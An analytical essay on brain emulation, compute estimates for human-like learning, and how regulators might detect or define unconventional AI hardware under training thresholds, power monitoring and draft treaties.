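A brain emulation would be a program built from a detailed scan of a particular brain. Its abilities would come from biology, as those of a culture of living neurons do, but its owner could copy it like any other file. Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation, even of a worm with 300 neurons. Another kind of program might learn as efficiently as a person without copying anyone's brain. Both kinds would probably run on ordinary chips, and both could stay below the thresholds for training compute.

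### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

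This definition excludes neuromorphic chips, which borrow some principles from nerve cells but do not reproduce any individual's brain. It also excludes large brain simulations with generic wiring. Researchers have run models approaching the size of a human brain on GPU clusters to test whether computers can handle the load, but the wiring in these models follows general rules because nobody has mapped a human brain's connections. The best-known project of this type, Blue Brain, set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

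Neural networks trained to imitate recordings of brain activity are not brain emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one project that used recordings from 284 worms to predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A regulator could count the compute used to train such a network in the usual way.

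### Scanning, translation and running

To scan a brain at the level of single connections, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain and produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

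Researchers then have to turn the map into a working model. A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that it doesn't give the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers can guess these values, take them from earlier experiments or adjust them until the model matches recordings from a living brain.

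To run the emulation, a computer updates every neuron many times a second and passes signals between them, while a real or simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* describes running the emulation as the most straightforward part.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard reference, concentrated on scanning. The neuroscientist Randal Koene objected that it did not explicitly address system identification, working out how an unknown system turns inputs into outputs (*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, MIRI, 2014). He argued that without solving that problem, nobody can say how detailed a scan has to be.

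### Computing needs at three levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, gives their estimates for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible. The table converts these estimates into numbers of H100s, assuming each chip runs at its 16-bit peak and draws 700 watts.

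| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the strength of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron as well | 10²² | 10 million | 7 GW |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 7,000 GW |

Present hardware could emulate the brain only at the spiking level. Doing so in real time would take about 3,400 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed. Even the table's figure of 1,000 exceeds the roughly 750 at which the American data-centre rule takes effect, so a real-time emulation on GPUs would be large enough for existing hardware controls to cover. An owner could use fewer chips by running the emulation more slowly.

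Memory may be a greater constraint than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would then need about a tenth of an H100's peak speed, but one to two terabytes of memory, which is as much as 13 to 25 H100s have. At the same rates per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need the speed of 26 to 350 H100s and the memory of 16,000 to 32,000. The human figures are rough, because human neurons may need more data than a mouse's. But a machine designed for emulation could combine a lot of memory with modest arithmetic speed, and TPP would understate what it could run, as it does for NorthPole.

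### Why a training threshold may never apply

Thresholds based on training compute could miss a brain emulation because it may need little training, though controls on its hardware would still apply. The best-known model of a whole fly brain, for example, has only one adjustable parameter, so there was almost nothing to train.

A human emulation might need far more adjustment than the fly model. Running in real time at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the emulation would perform 10²⁵ operations in 116 days and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. If the developer spent that long fitting it to data, a regulator could reasonably count the work as training. A regulator might even count ordinary use, because an emulation that could form memories would keep changing its own connections, though the developer could reply that this is inference. Even if the regulator prevailed, the emulation might have had all the scanned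 person's abilities from its first day, months before it reached either threshold.

### Worm, fish, fly and mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. The table shows what they reported for four animals as of late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
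| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, in several animals | About half the neurons | Crawling, and steering by chemical cues |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Control of eye position; holding still in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | The upper third, at single-cell resolution | Feeding and grooming responses |
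| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% | Small pieces of cortex |

Sceptics most often cite the worm. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and Schons acknowledges the complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm. Researchers have since stimulated single neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 neurons and controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body moves in a realistic zigzag but does little else.

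A model based on the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one zebrafish correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team recorded over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours and preserved its brain for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the larva's connectome within about a year, which would give researchers the wiring and activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from the same animal.

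The fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, comes closest to a whole-brain emulation. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets each connection's strength to its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant. The team chose the constant so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model then matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. It leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, most chemical modulation and all spontaneous firing.

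This success may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what each circuit does, whereas learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex. Two mice with the same general wiring plan could therefore behave quite differently because their connection strengths differ, and a connectome does not give those strengths.

### The disputed fly "upload"

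In March 2026, Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. For example, one pair steers and another neuron sets the forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these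 commands into leg movements. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They describe the visual input as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

The fly's ability to walk therefore comes mainly from the trained controllers. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested what such training can do by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team trained the combination to walk, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that any random network might work as well in Eon's system, and that Eon has not published enough detail to tell. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, concedes that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and would prefer to call it a digital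 twin or an embodied model.

Shiu's original model has better support, because its predictions agreed with experiments on real flies and came from the wiring without a trained controller. A fair test of Eon's fly would be to replace its connectome with a scrambled one and retrain the controllers. If the scrambled fly behaved just as well, the scan would have contributed nothing to the behavior.

A new connectome prompted another wave of demonstrations in September 2026. It covers about 166,000 neurons of a male fly, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, and enthusiasts soon used it to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most did not connect sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The Beat Saber player had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

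### Two separate bottlenecks

The main obstacle to scanning is cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To scan a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. The images of one human brain would also fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression. The largest human sample so far is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

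Recording brain activity faces physical limits as well as high costs. Researchers can image a preserved brain for years, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive, without damaging it and fast enough to catch individual spikes. Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

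They propose studying small animals to learn how brain structure determines function, then using those rules to infer what nobody can record in large animals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likewise treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working emulation as two largely independent problems. A regulator who tracked only the price of scanning could therefore expect emulation much too early. Researchers have mapped only 120,000 of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and Eon's two-year plan to emulate a mouse brain would need breakthroughs on both problems.

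### The computation in thirty years of learning

A program could match human learning without copying a brain. To estimate how much computation it might need, one can multiply the brain's computing power by the time a person takes to become an expert.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the most detailed estimate of the brain's computing power. In his summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he considers it "more likely than not" that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the 16-bit peak of one H100, is enough. His figure is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's for a spiking emulation because he estimated what it would take to perform the brain's tasks, which a program might do without reproducing every spike.

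Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so the calculation is:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 10²⁴ operations

This is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much compute, and Grok 4's about 500 times as much.

One of Carlsmith's methods, which adds up the signalling and learning in the brain, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table shows how this range affects the total. Its last column assumes that each H100 sustains 30 per cent of its peak speed.

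| FLOP/s | Operations in 30 years | H100s needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking emulation) | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |

At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the unrounded total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but just below California's. The hardware needed could therefore be anything from a single chip to a large data centre. On Carlsmith's central figure, a hundred H100s would be enough, which is far too few to fall under the American data-centre rule.

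People also learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 330 million words. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model SpikingBrain was built from, trained on 18 trillion tokens, around 50,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because they also learn from sight, touch and trying things out. Even so, it suggests that today's training methods are far from the best possible.

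### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks someone could discover a learning method as powerful as the brain's, and that it would need very little compute. His *Foom & Doom 1* revisits an older scenario associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or even days, before governments can react.

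Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that such a method exists. A person learns language, mathematics or a profession within a few decades, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Evolution cannot have stored this knowledge in advance, since our distant ancestors did not do calculus. The genome also holds less than a gigabyte of data, far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's some hundred trillion connections. Most of an adult's knowledge must therefore come from learning, and the instructions for building a brain that can learn must be fairly compact.

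Byrnes expects this method to differ from today's language models. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found it already. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields but offers counterexamples, including wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which people could have invented much earlier. These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but they are weak evidence about a problem that thousands of well-funded researchers are already trying to solve.

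### Evolution and the cost of the search

The lifetime calculation of 10²⁴ operations covers only learning after birth and leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has specialised regions, reflexes, drives and learning rules that natural selection refined over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer would have to supply equivalents. Evolution passes its results on through the genome, so the developer would have to find a compact design but would not need to repeat evolution's whole history. Nobody knows how much computation that would take. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't help, because it concerns the hardware needed once the right software exists.

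The search for a design could take a lot of computation even if the finished program needed little. A developer who tried a thousand designs and gave each a full lifetime of training would use 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as Grok 4, though small trials could eliminate most designs with far fewer. The need for computation favours organisations with large computers, including a monopolist, over a small team. The search would not trigger training thresholds, because they apply to each model separately and every trial would fall below them. The difficulty of the search would protect a monopoly only until the method leaked, since anyone who had it could then train a model with about a hundred chips.

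Another objection is that conventional AI could reach dangerous capability, or discover the brain-like method itself, before any small team does, if language models keep improving at their recent rate. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised by how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become while remaining friendly.

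Efficient learning may also arrive gradually. By the estimates cited earlier, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the available compute every nine months. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction in training compute takes between six and seven doublings, or about five years. If the trend continues, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁴ by the early 2030s, on ordinary chips and without insights from neuroscience.

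## Whether an unfamiliar kind of computer would be noticed in time

A computer that no rule covers still uses electricity and gives off heat. Its builders need suppliers for its parts, and they may publish or talk about their work. The machine would escape oversight only if nobody noticed it from these clues in time and governments were too slow to change their rules. Both depend on how efficient the machine is and how long it takes to scale from the laboratory to a dangerous size.

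### The electricity behind a large training run

Electricity is the most general clue, because nearly all the power a computer uses ends up as heat, whether it computes with transistors, lasers or nerve cells. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so each operation takes:

700 W ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules

A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, therefore takes about 7 × 10¹³ joules. Spread over 100 days, that is an average of about 8 megawatts. Hardware 100 times as efficient would need only about 80 kilowatts.

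Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the rest of the server needs power too. At 30 per cent of peak speed, the same run would need about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so the run would draw about 51 megawatts, not counting cooling.

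The table applies both calculations to runs of different sizes. The smallest is the limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on larger runs.

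| Operations in 100 days | H100s at peak speed, chips only | H100s at 30% of peak, with servers | Hardware 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft treaty) | 80 kW | 510 kW | 0.8–5 kW |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 0.8 MW | 5 MW | 8–51 kW |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 8 MW | 51 MW | 80–510 kW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 41 MW | 250 MW | 0.4–2.5 MW |

### What satellites and power records can pick up

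Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements and asked how small a data centre can be before each detection method fails. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

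Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw about the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect one by one, but a site drawing 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other scientific computing, and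 that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method.

By the more realistic calculation, a fivefold gain in efficiency would bring a 10²⁶ run down to about 10 megawatts. Ordinary chips may achieve this before any unfamiliar machine does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that performance per watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise fivefold in three and a half years and a hundredfold in ten. None of the neuromorphic, analog or optical machines described earlier has shown a hundredfold advantage in training a large model.

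Power monitoring would probably still detect the largest runs, because developers have been increasing their compute faster than chips have become more efficient. Runs of a fixed size will gradually become undetectable as chips improve. Power monitoring is therefore more useful for tracking who is ahead than for stopping anyone from reaching a particular level of capability.

### Why Landauer's limit offers little help

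Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) describes Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose that each 16-bit operation erases 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure. The minimum energy would then be 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, about 1/250,000 of what an H100 uses. A machine at this limit could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on about 33 watts, less than many light bulbs use. Monitors would already struggle after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, so a limit another 2,500 times lower doesn't help them in practice.

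*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the limit does not apply to logically reversible computing, in which the machine can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs.

The energy needed to move data is a better guide to what conventional chips can achieve. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from external memory. Reading a 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations. But engineers are developing in-memory computing to avoid this energy use, so regulators cannot treat it as a permanent minimum.

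### Purchases and chip designs

Sales records are among the best leads on hidden GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million to their owners. They estimate that about a million may be truly unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Monitors could not estimate such a limit for unconventional machines without comparable production figures.

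Unfamiliar hardware would also prolong the search for hidden computers. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to look for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. If someone can build a computer outside those factories, inspectors have to keep looking.

Monitors can also track purchases other than AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many other specialised components, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track key parts. This works only if officials know which parts matter. The lasers or electrode arrays in an unfamiliar machine also have many ordinary buyers.

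New chips are easier to trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, including monitoring chip-design software and chip factories. The designer of an advanced chip needs software from a supplier such as Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, and a design kit specific to the factory that will make the chip. A spiking or analog chip made in a commercial factory requires much the same process. The factory would know about the design before anyone could install the chips in large numbers, although it might not recognise what they were for. These companies would have no part in producing living tissue or most of Microsoft's optical machine.

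### People, publications and inspections

A person who knows about a secret project can report it whatever hardware it uses. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert AI projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants' families and paying rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But employees are less likely to report a machine that no rule covers, because they might reasonably believe the work is legal.

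Small projects would be harder to notice. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to detect large secret efforts, but concede that work on an alternative to today's AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

Scientific papers give the earliest warning today. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses open literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher proposes the same for AI. Most of what outsiders know about neuromorphic, optical and living-neuron computers comes from researchers and companies that wanted attention. A state running a secret programme would not want attention, but if a productive group suddenly stopped publishing, monitors would have a reason to ask why.

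Inspectors may also have to learn to recognise unfamiliar kinds of computer. Scher and colleagues say that server racks and cooling equipment make a data centre immediately recognisable to anyone inside it. An inspector who had seen only GPU racks might mistake a room of optical benches or cell incubators for an ordinary laboratory.

### How much warning history suggests

Some computing technologies have spent decades in the laboratory. The engineer Carver Mead introduced the term "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s, and other researchers built optical neural networks in the same decade. Neither neuromorphic nor optical hardware has yet trained a leading AI model. Ten years after Gokmen and Vlasov's proposal, analog training of language models still exists only in simulation.

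GPUs came into use for AI much faster, over five to ten years. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Five years later, a neural network trained on two gaming cards won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few more years, GPUs were the standard hardware for deep learning.

Factories were already making GPUs in large numbers for video games when researchers began using them for AI. The researchers needed new software and a suitable method, but nobody had to invent a device or build a production line. A regulator should therefore expect the least warning when companies already mass-produce the hardware for another purpose. Flash memory and optical links deserve attention because the dense analog prototype from IBM and Micron builds on flash, and optical processors share parts with optical links.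 Both kinds of computer would still need custom components.

If a more efficient learning method ran on ordinary chips, there might be no change in hardware to reveal it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

These few cases give only a rough idea of how much warning to expect. All of them come from fairly open research, and most neuromorphic and optical projects had small budgets compared with those of today's AI companies. A government cut off from GPUs by a monopoly would have a much stronger reason to spend heavily on an alternative.

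### If AI speeds up hardware research

People did nearly all the research behind these examples. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. If they can also do hardware research, they could design more efficient chips, which would run more AI for the same money, and that AI would then design the next generation of chips. Neuromorphic and analog computing might gain even more from this than GPUs, since they have fewer specialists and many unsolved design problems.

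Manufacturing and testing limit the speed of this feedback loop, however quickly AI can design a chip. Tests for ageing or drift can take months, and so can growing a culture of neurons. If a ten-year programme consisted of six years of analysis and design and four of manufacturing and testing, using AI to do the first part ten times as fast would shorten the programme to 4.6 years, and even instant design would not bring it below four.

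Simulation could replace some of those tests, but not all. Scher notes that, according to AI developers, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and new hardware seems at least as likely to have this problem. He also says that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research.

Production also takes time. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today, but they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need much less compute. A design that could be made with older manufacturing equipment would avoid much of the delay.

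A monopolist would probably benefit most from faster research, because it could use the best AI and the most computers to find dangerous designs before others did. But an outsider with an older AI model might complete one promising design. A cautious regulator should plan for having only a few years' warning about hardware that existing factories can make, even though neuromorphic and optical computing have taken decades.

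### What the draft agreements say about new hardware

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer GPUs or ordinary processors. Of the eight proposals they compare, one would restrict exports of non-AI chips and two would monitor where AI researchers work.

MIRI's draft treaty goes further than most. Its definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes if it can be effectively repurposed for AI. However, the definition covers only "advanced" chips, which are those made on a process of 28 nanometres or newer. This includes NorthPole and SpiNNaker 2 but, on a plain reading, excludes Peking University's 40-nanometre equation solver and living neurons, which the American chip entry also excludes.

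Article VIII of the draft also restricts research on more capable AI, training across scattered sites, the manufacture of AI-relevant chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Scher and colleagues explain that efficient chips would make a data centre easier to conceal. They leave open later restrictions on other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired methods and connectome mapping. They admit that the agreement would fail if an approach that needed far less computing power succeeded.

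The treaty's rules would allow a quick response to a new machine. The head of its technical body could widen the restrictions on research immediately, but extending the change beyond 30 days would require approval from an executive council. The council would also have to approve any surprise inspection, and the suspected country would then have 24 hours to grant access. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so they could amend the rules quickly if they agreed, but either could block an inspection of its own secret project.

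### The case for and against banning the research

A research ban would allow monitors to act when a laboratory began work on a much more efficient training machine, instead of waiting until someone had built a large one. It could also keep power monitoring useful by slowing efficiency gains. Many people would obey the ban. Scher guesses that effort on prohibited AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

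Enforcement would be easier for hardware than for software. Scher cites a finding that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop around half of the new methods in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Manufacturing a new device leaves more evidence, although a university can make and test a small prototype without attracting much notice.

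Restricting this research could do considerable harm to science, because medicine, telecommunications and neuroscience also draw on it. A ban on more efficient chips would also raise the electricity use of every permitted AI service. MIRI's draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medicine, to limit the damage, but a better memory device has no single application.

Effective monitoring would intrude on people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

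Whoever defined the banned research would also gain power over rivals. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of locking in a harmful world order as "Mid" under a global halt and "High" under an American project to control AI development worldwide. The reply does not justify a permanent monopoly, because its holder would keep developing AI and could declare any competing hardware dangerous. MIRI intends its halt to end once the world can develop the technology safely.

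A ban could even reduce the warning that monitors receive. The draft treaty forbids publishing prohibited research, so the authorities would lose much of the literature that now shows what unfamiliar machines can do. While these machines remain far from training a large model, requiring laboratories to report their work would preserve most of the warning and be much less burdensome than a ban. The draft already allows scientists to carry out "controlled" research under monitoring. A ban would be easier to justify if a machine trained a sizeable model with a small fraction of the energy a GPU uses, because the remaining obstacles might then be mainly in manufacturing.

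## Ways to define what is to be monitored

Reporting duties, licences and bans all depend on a definition of what they apply to. Present rules mostly refer to digital chips and digital operations, so they leave some unfamiliar machines uncounted. A drafter could instead name types of device, count equivalent operations, set a reference task, measure energy or cost, test capability, regulate the developer, or combine several triggers. Four cases help to compare these approaches:

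- a rack of 1,152 spiking chips like those in Intel's Hala Point, which matches between 0.4 and ten H100s and draws 2.6 kilowatts;
- an optical accelerator like Lightmatter's, joined to ordinary processors;
- a culture of 800,000 living neurons on electrodes, as in Cortical Labs' CL1;
- an emulation of a human brain at the level of spikes, running in real time on about 3,400 H100s in ordinary servers.

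Only the emulation would be worrying at the size described, and nobody can build it yet. A good definition would exclude the other three today but cover a successor powerful enough to run or train a dangerous model.

### Named types of device

The simplest rule is a list of machines:

> This rule applies to any computer that calculates mainly with spiking circuits, analog circuits, light or living nerve cells.

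A customs officer or inspector could apply this rule by reading a design document or looking inside the machine, without rating its speed. The rule covers the spiking rack and the culture at any size, so students with prototypes and laboratories that test drugs on neurons would also bear the burden of complying. The optical accelerator is a borderline case, because its electronics do much of the computing and someone has to decide what "mainly" means. The emulation falls outside the rule because its servers are ordinary. Adding emulations to the list would solve that problem, but the list would still omit the next unfamiliar machine.

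China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 includes some entries of this type. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs for 2.5- and 3-dimensional AI chips, which have several pieces of silicon placed side by side or stacked. These entries control knowledge rather than machines. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has said products made with the listed technologies are not themselves controlled.

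*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* proposes sorting machines by how easily regulators can oversee them. The categories would depend on whether a machine's weights stay fixed, keep changing as it learns, or exist as analog states. These categories would help an inspector decide how to audit an unfamiliar machine, but they wouldn't show how powerful it is. A toy robot that keeps learning would be in the same category as a very large spiking computer. Any list of types therefore needs a minimum performance threshold, which requires a unit of measurement.

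### Operations and their equivalents

One way to get a common unit is to extend the present count:

> Training compute includes every operation that a digital computer would need to reach the same result with the same accuracy, whatever physical process produces it.

This would also count computation done with light, so a developer could not truthfully report a partly optical training run as much smaller than it was.

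Developers can usually calculate the equivalent count from the network's size and the amount of training data. An auditor can then check it against the machine's measured speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the European Commission, lists agreement between the two kinds of estimate as one way to verify a developer's figure.

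The estimates may differ widely for unfamiliar hardware. Hala Point's advertised speed is about 26 times the speed implied by its synaptic rate. A regulator could use the higher estimate to decide which machines must be reported and the lower one to decide which to restrict. The owner of a machine that qualified only under the higher estimate would have to report it and allow measurements, but would face no limits on its use.

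The rule also has to specify which digital method to use for comparison, because a developer who wants a low count will choose the most efficient one. The regulator could avoid disputes by publishing a reference method for each common type of network.

A similar conversion could account for better software. "Effective compute" would measure a training run by the number of operations it would have needed with a base year's software, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate it. There is no agreed conversion for living neurons either.

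The emulation poses a different problem because its operations can be counted, but few of them may be training. If the operations used to run it also counted, its total would pass 10²⁵ in 116 days. However, that rule would also cover every popular chatbot, because the operations used to answer users would count too. A narrower option, based on a recommendation by Erben and colleagues, is to count all computation that directly contributes to changes in a model's weights. An emulation that formed new memories would then keep adding to its total, while a chatbot with fixed weights would not.

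### Performance on a reference task

A regulator could avoid converting operations altogether by setting every machine the same job:

> This rule applies to any machine that can run the reference network faster than a stated speed, or train it to a stated accuracy within 100 days.

The closest existing precedent is NeuroBench, a set of tests that a consortium of universities and companies proposed in 2023. According to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, makers of neuromorphic chips had previously reported results in different units and chosen tasks that suited their own designs. NeuroBench measures accuracy, delay and energy on neuromorphic chips, GPUs and ordinary processors. But its tasks include recognising handwritten digits and hand gestures, and a good score on these does not show that a machine could run a large language model.

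The size of the reference network can change how machines rank. IBM's NorthPole cards did much better on a small language model than expected from their peak arithmetic rate, but thousands of them would be needed to hold a model with a trillion weights. A fair test would need a small network, a large network and a separate training task.

Engineers could convert a network for the spiking rack or the optical accelerator, but nobody can load one into a culture of neurons, so the culture would score zero. That is the right result today, but a future culture that had learned something dangerous in its own way would also score zero. The emulation's servers would score the same as any other cluster of 3,400 H100s, so the score would provide no information about the emulation itself.

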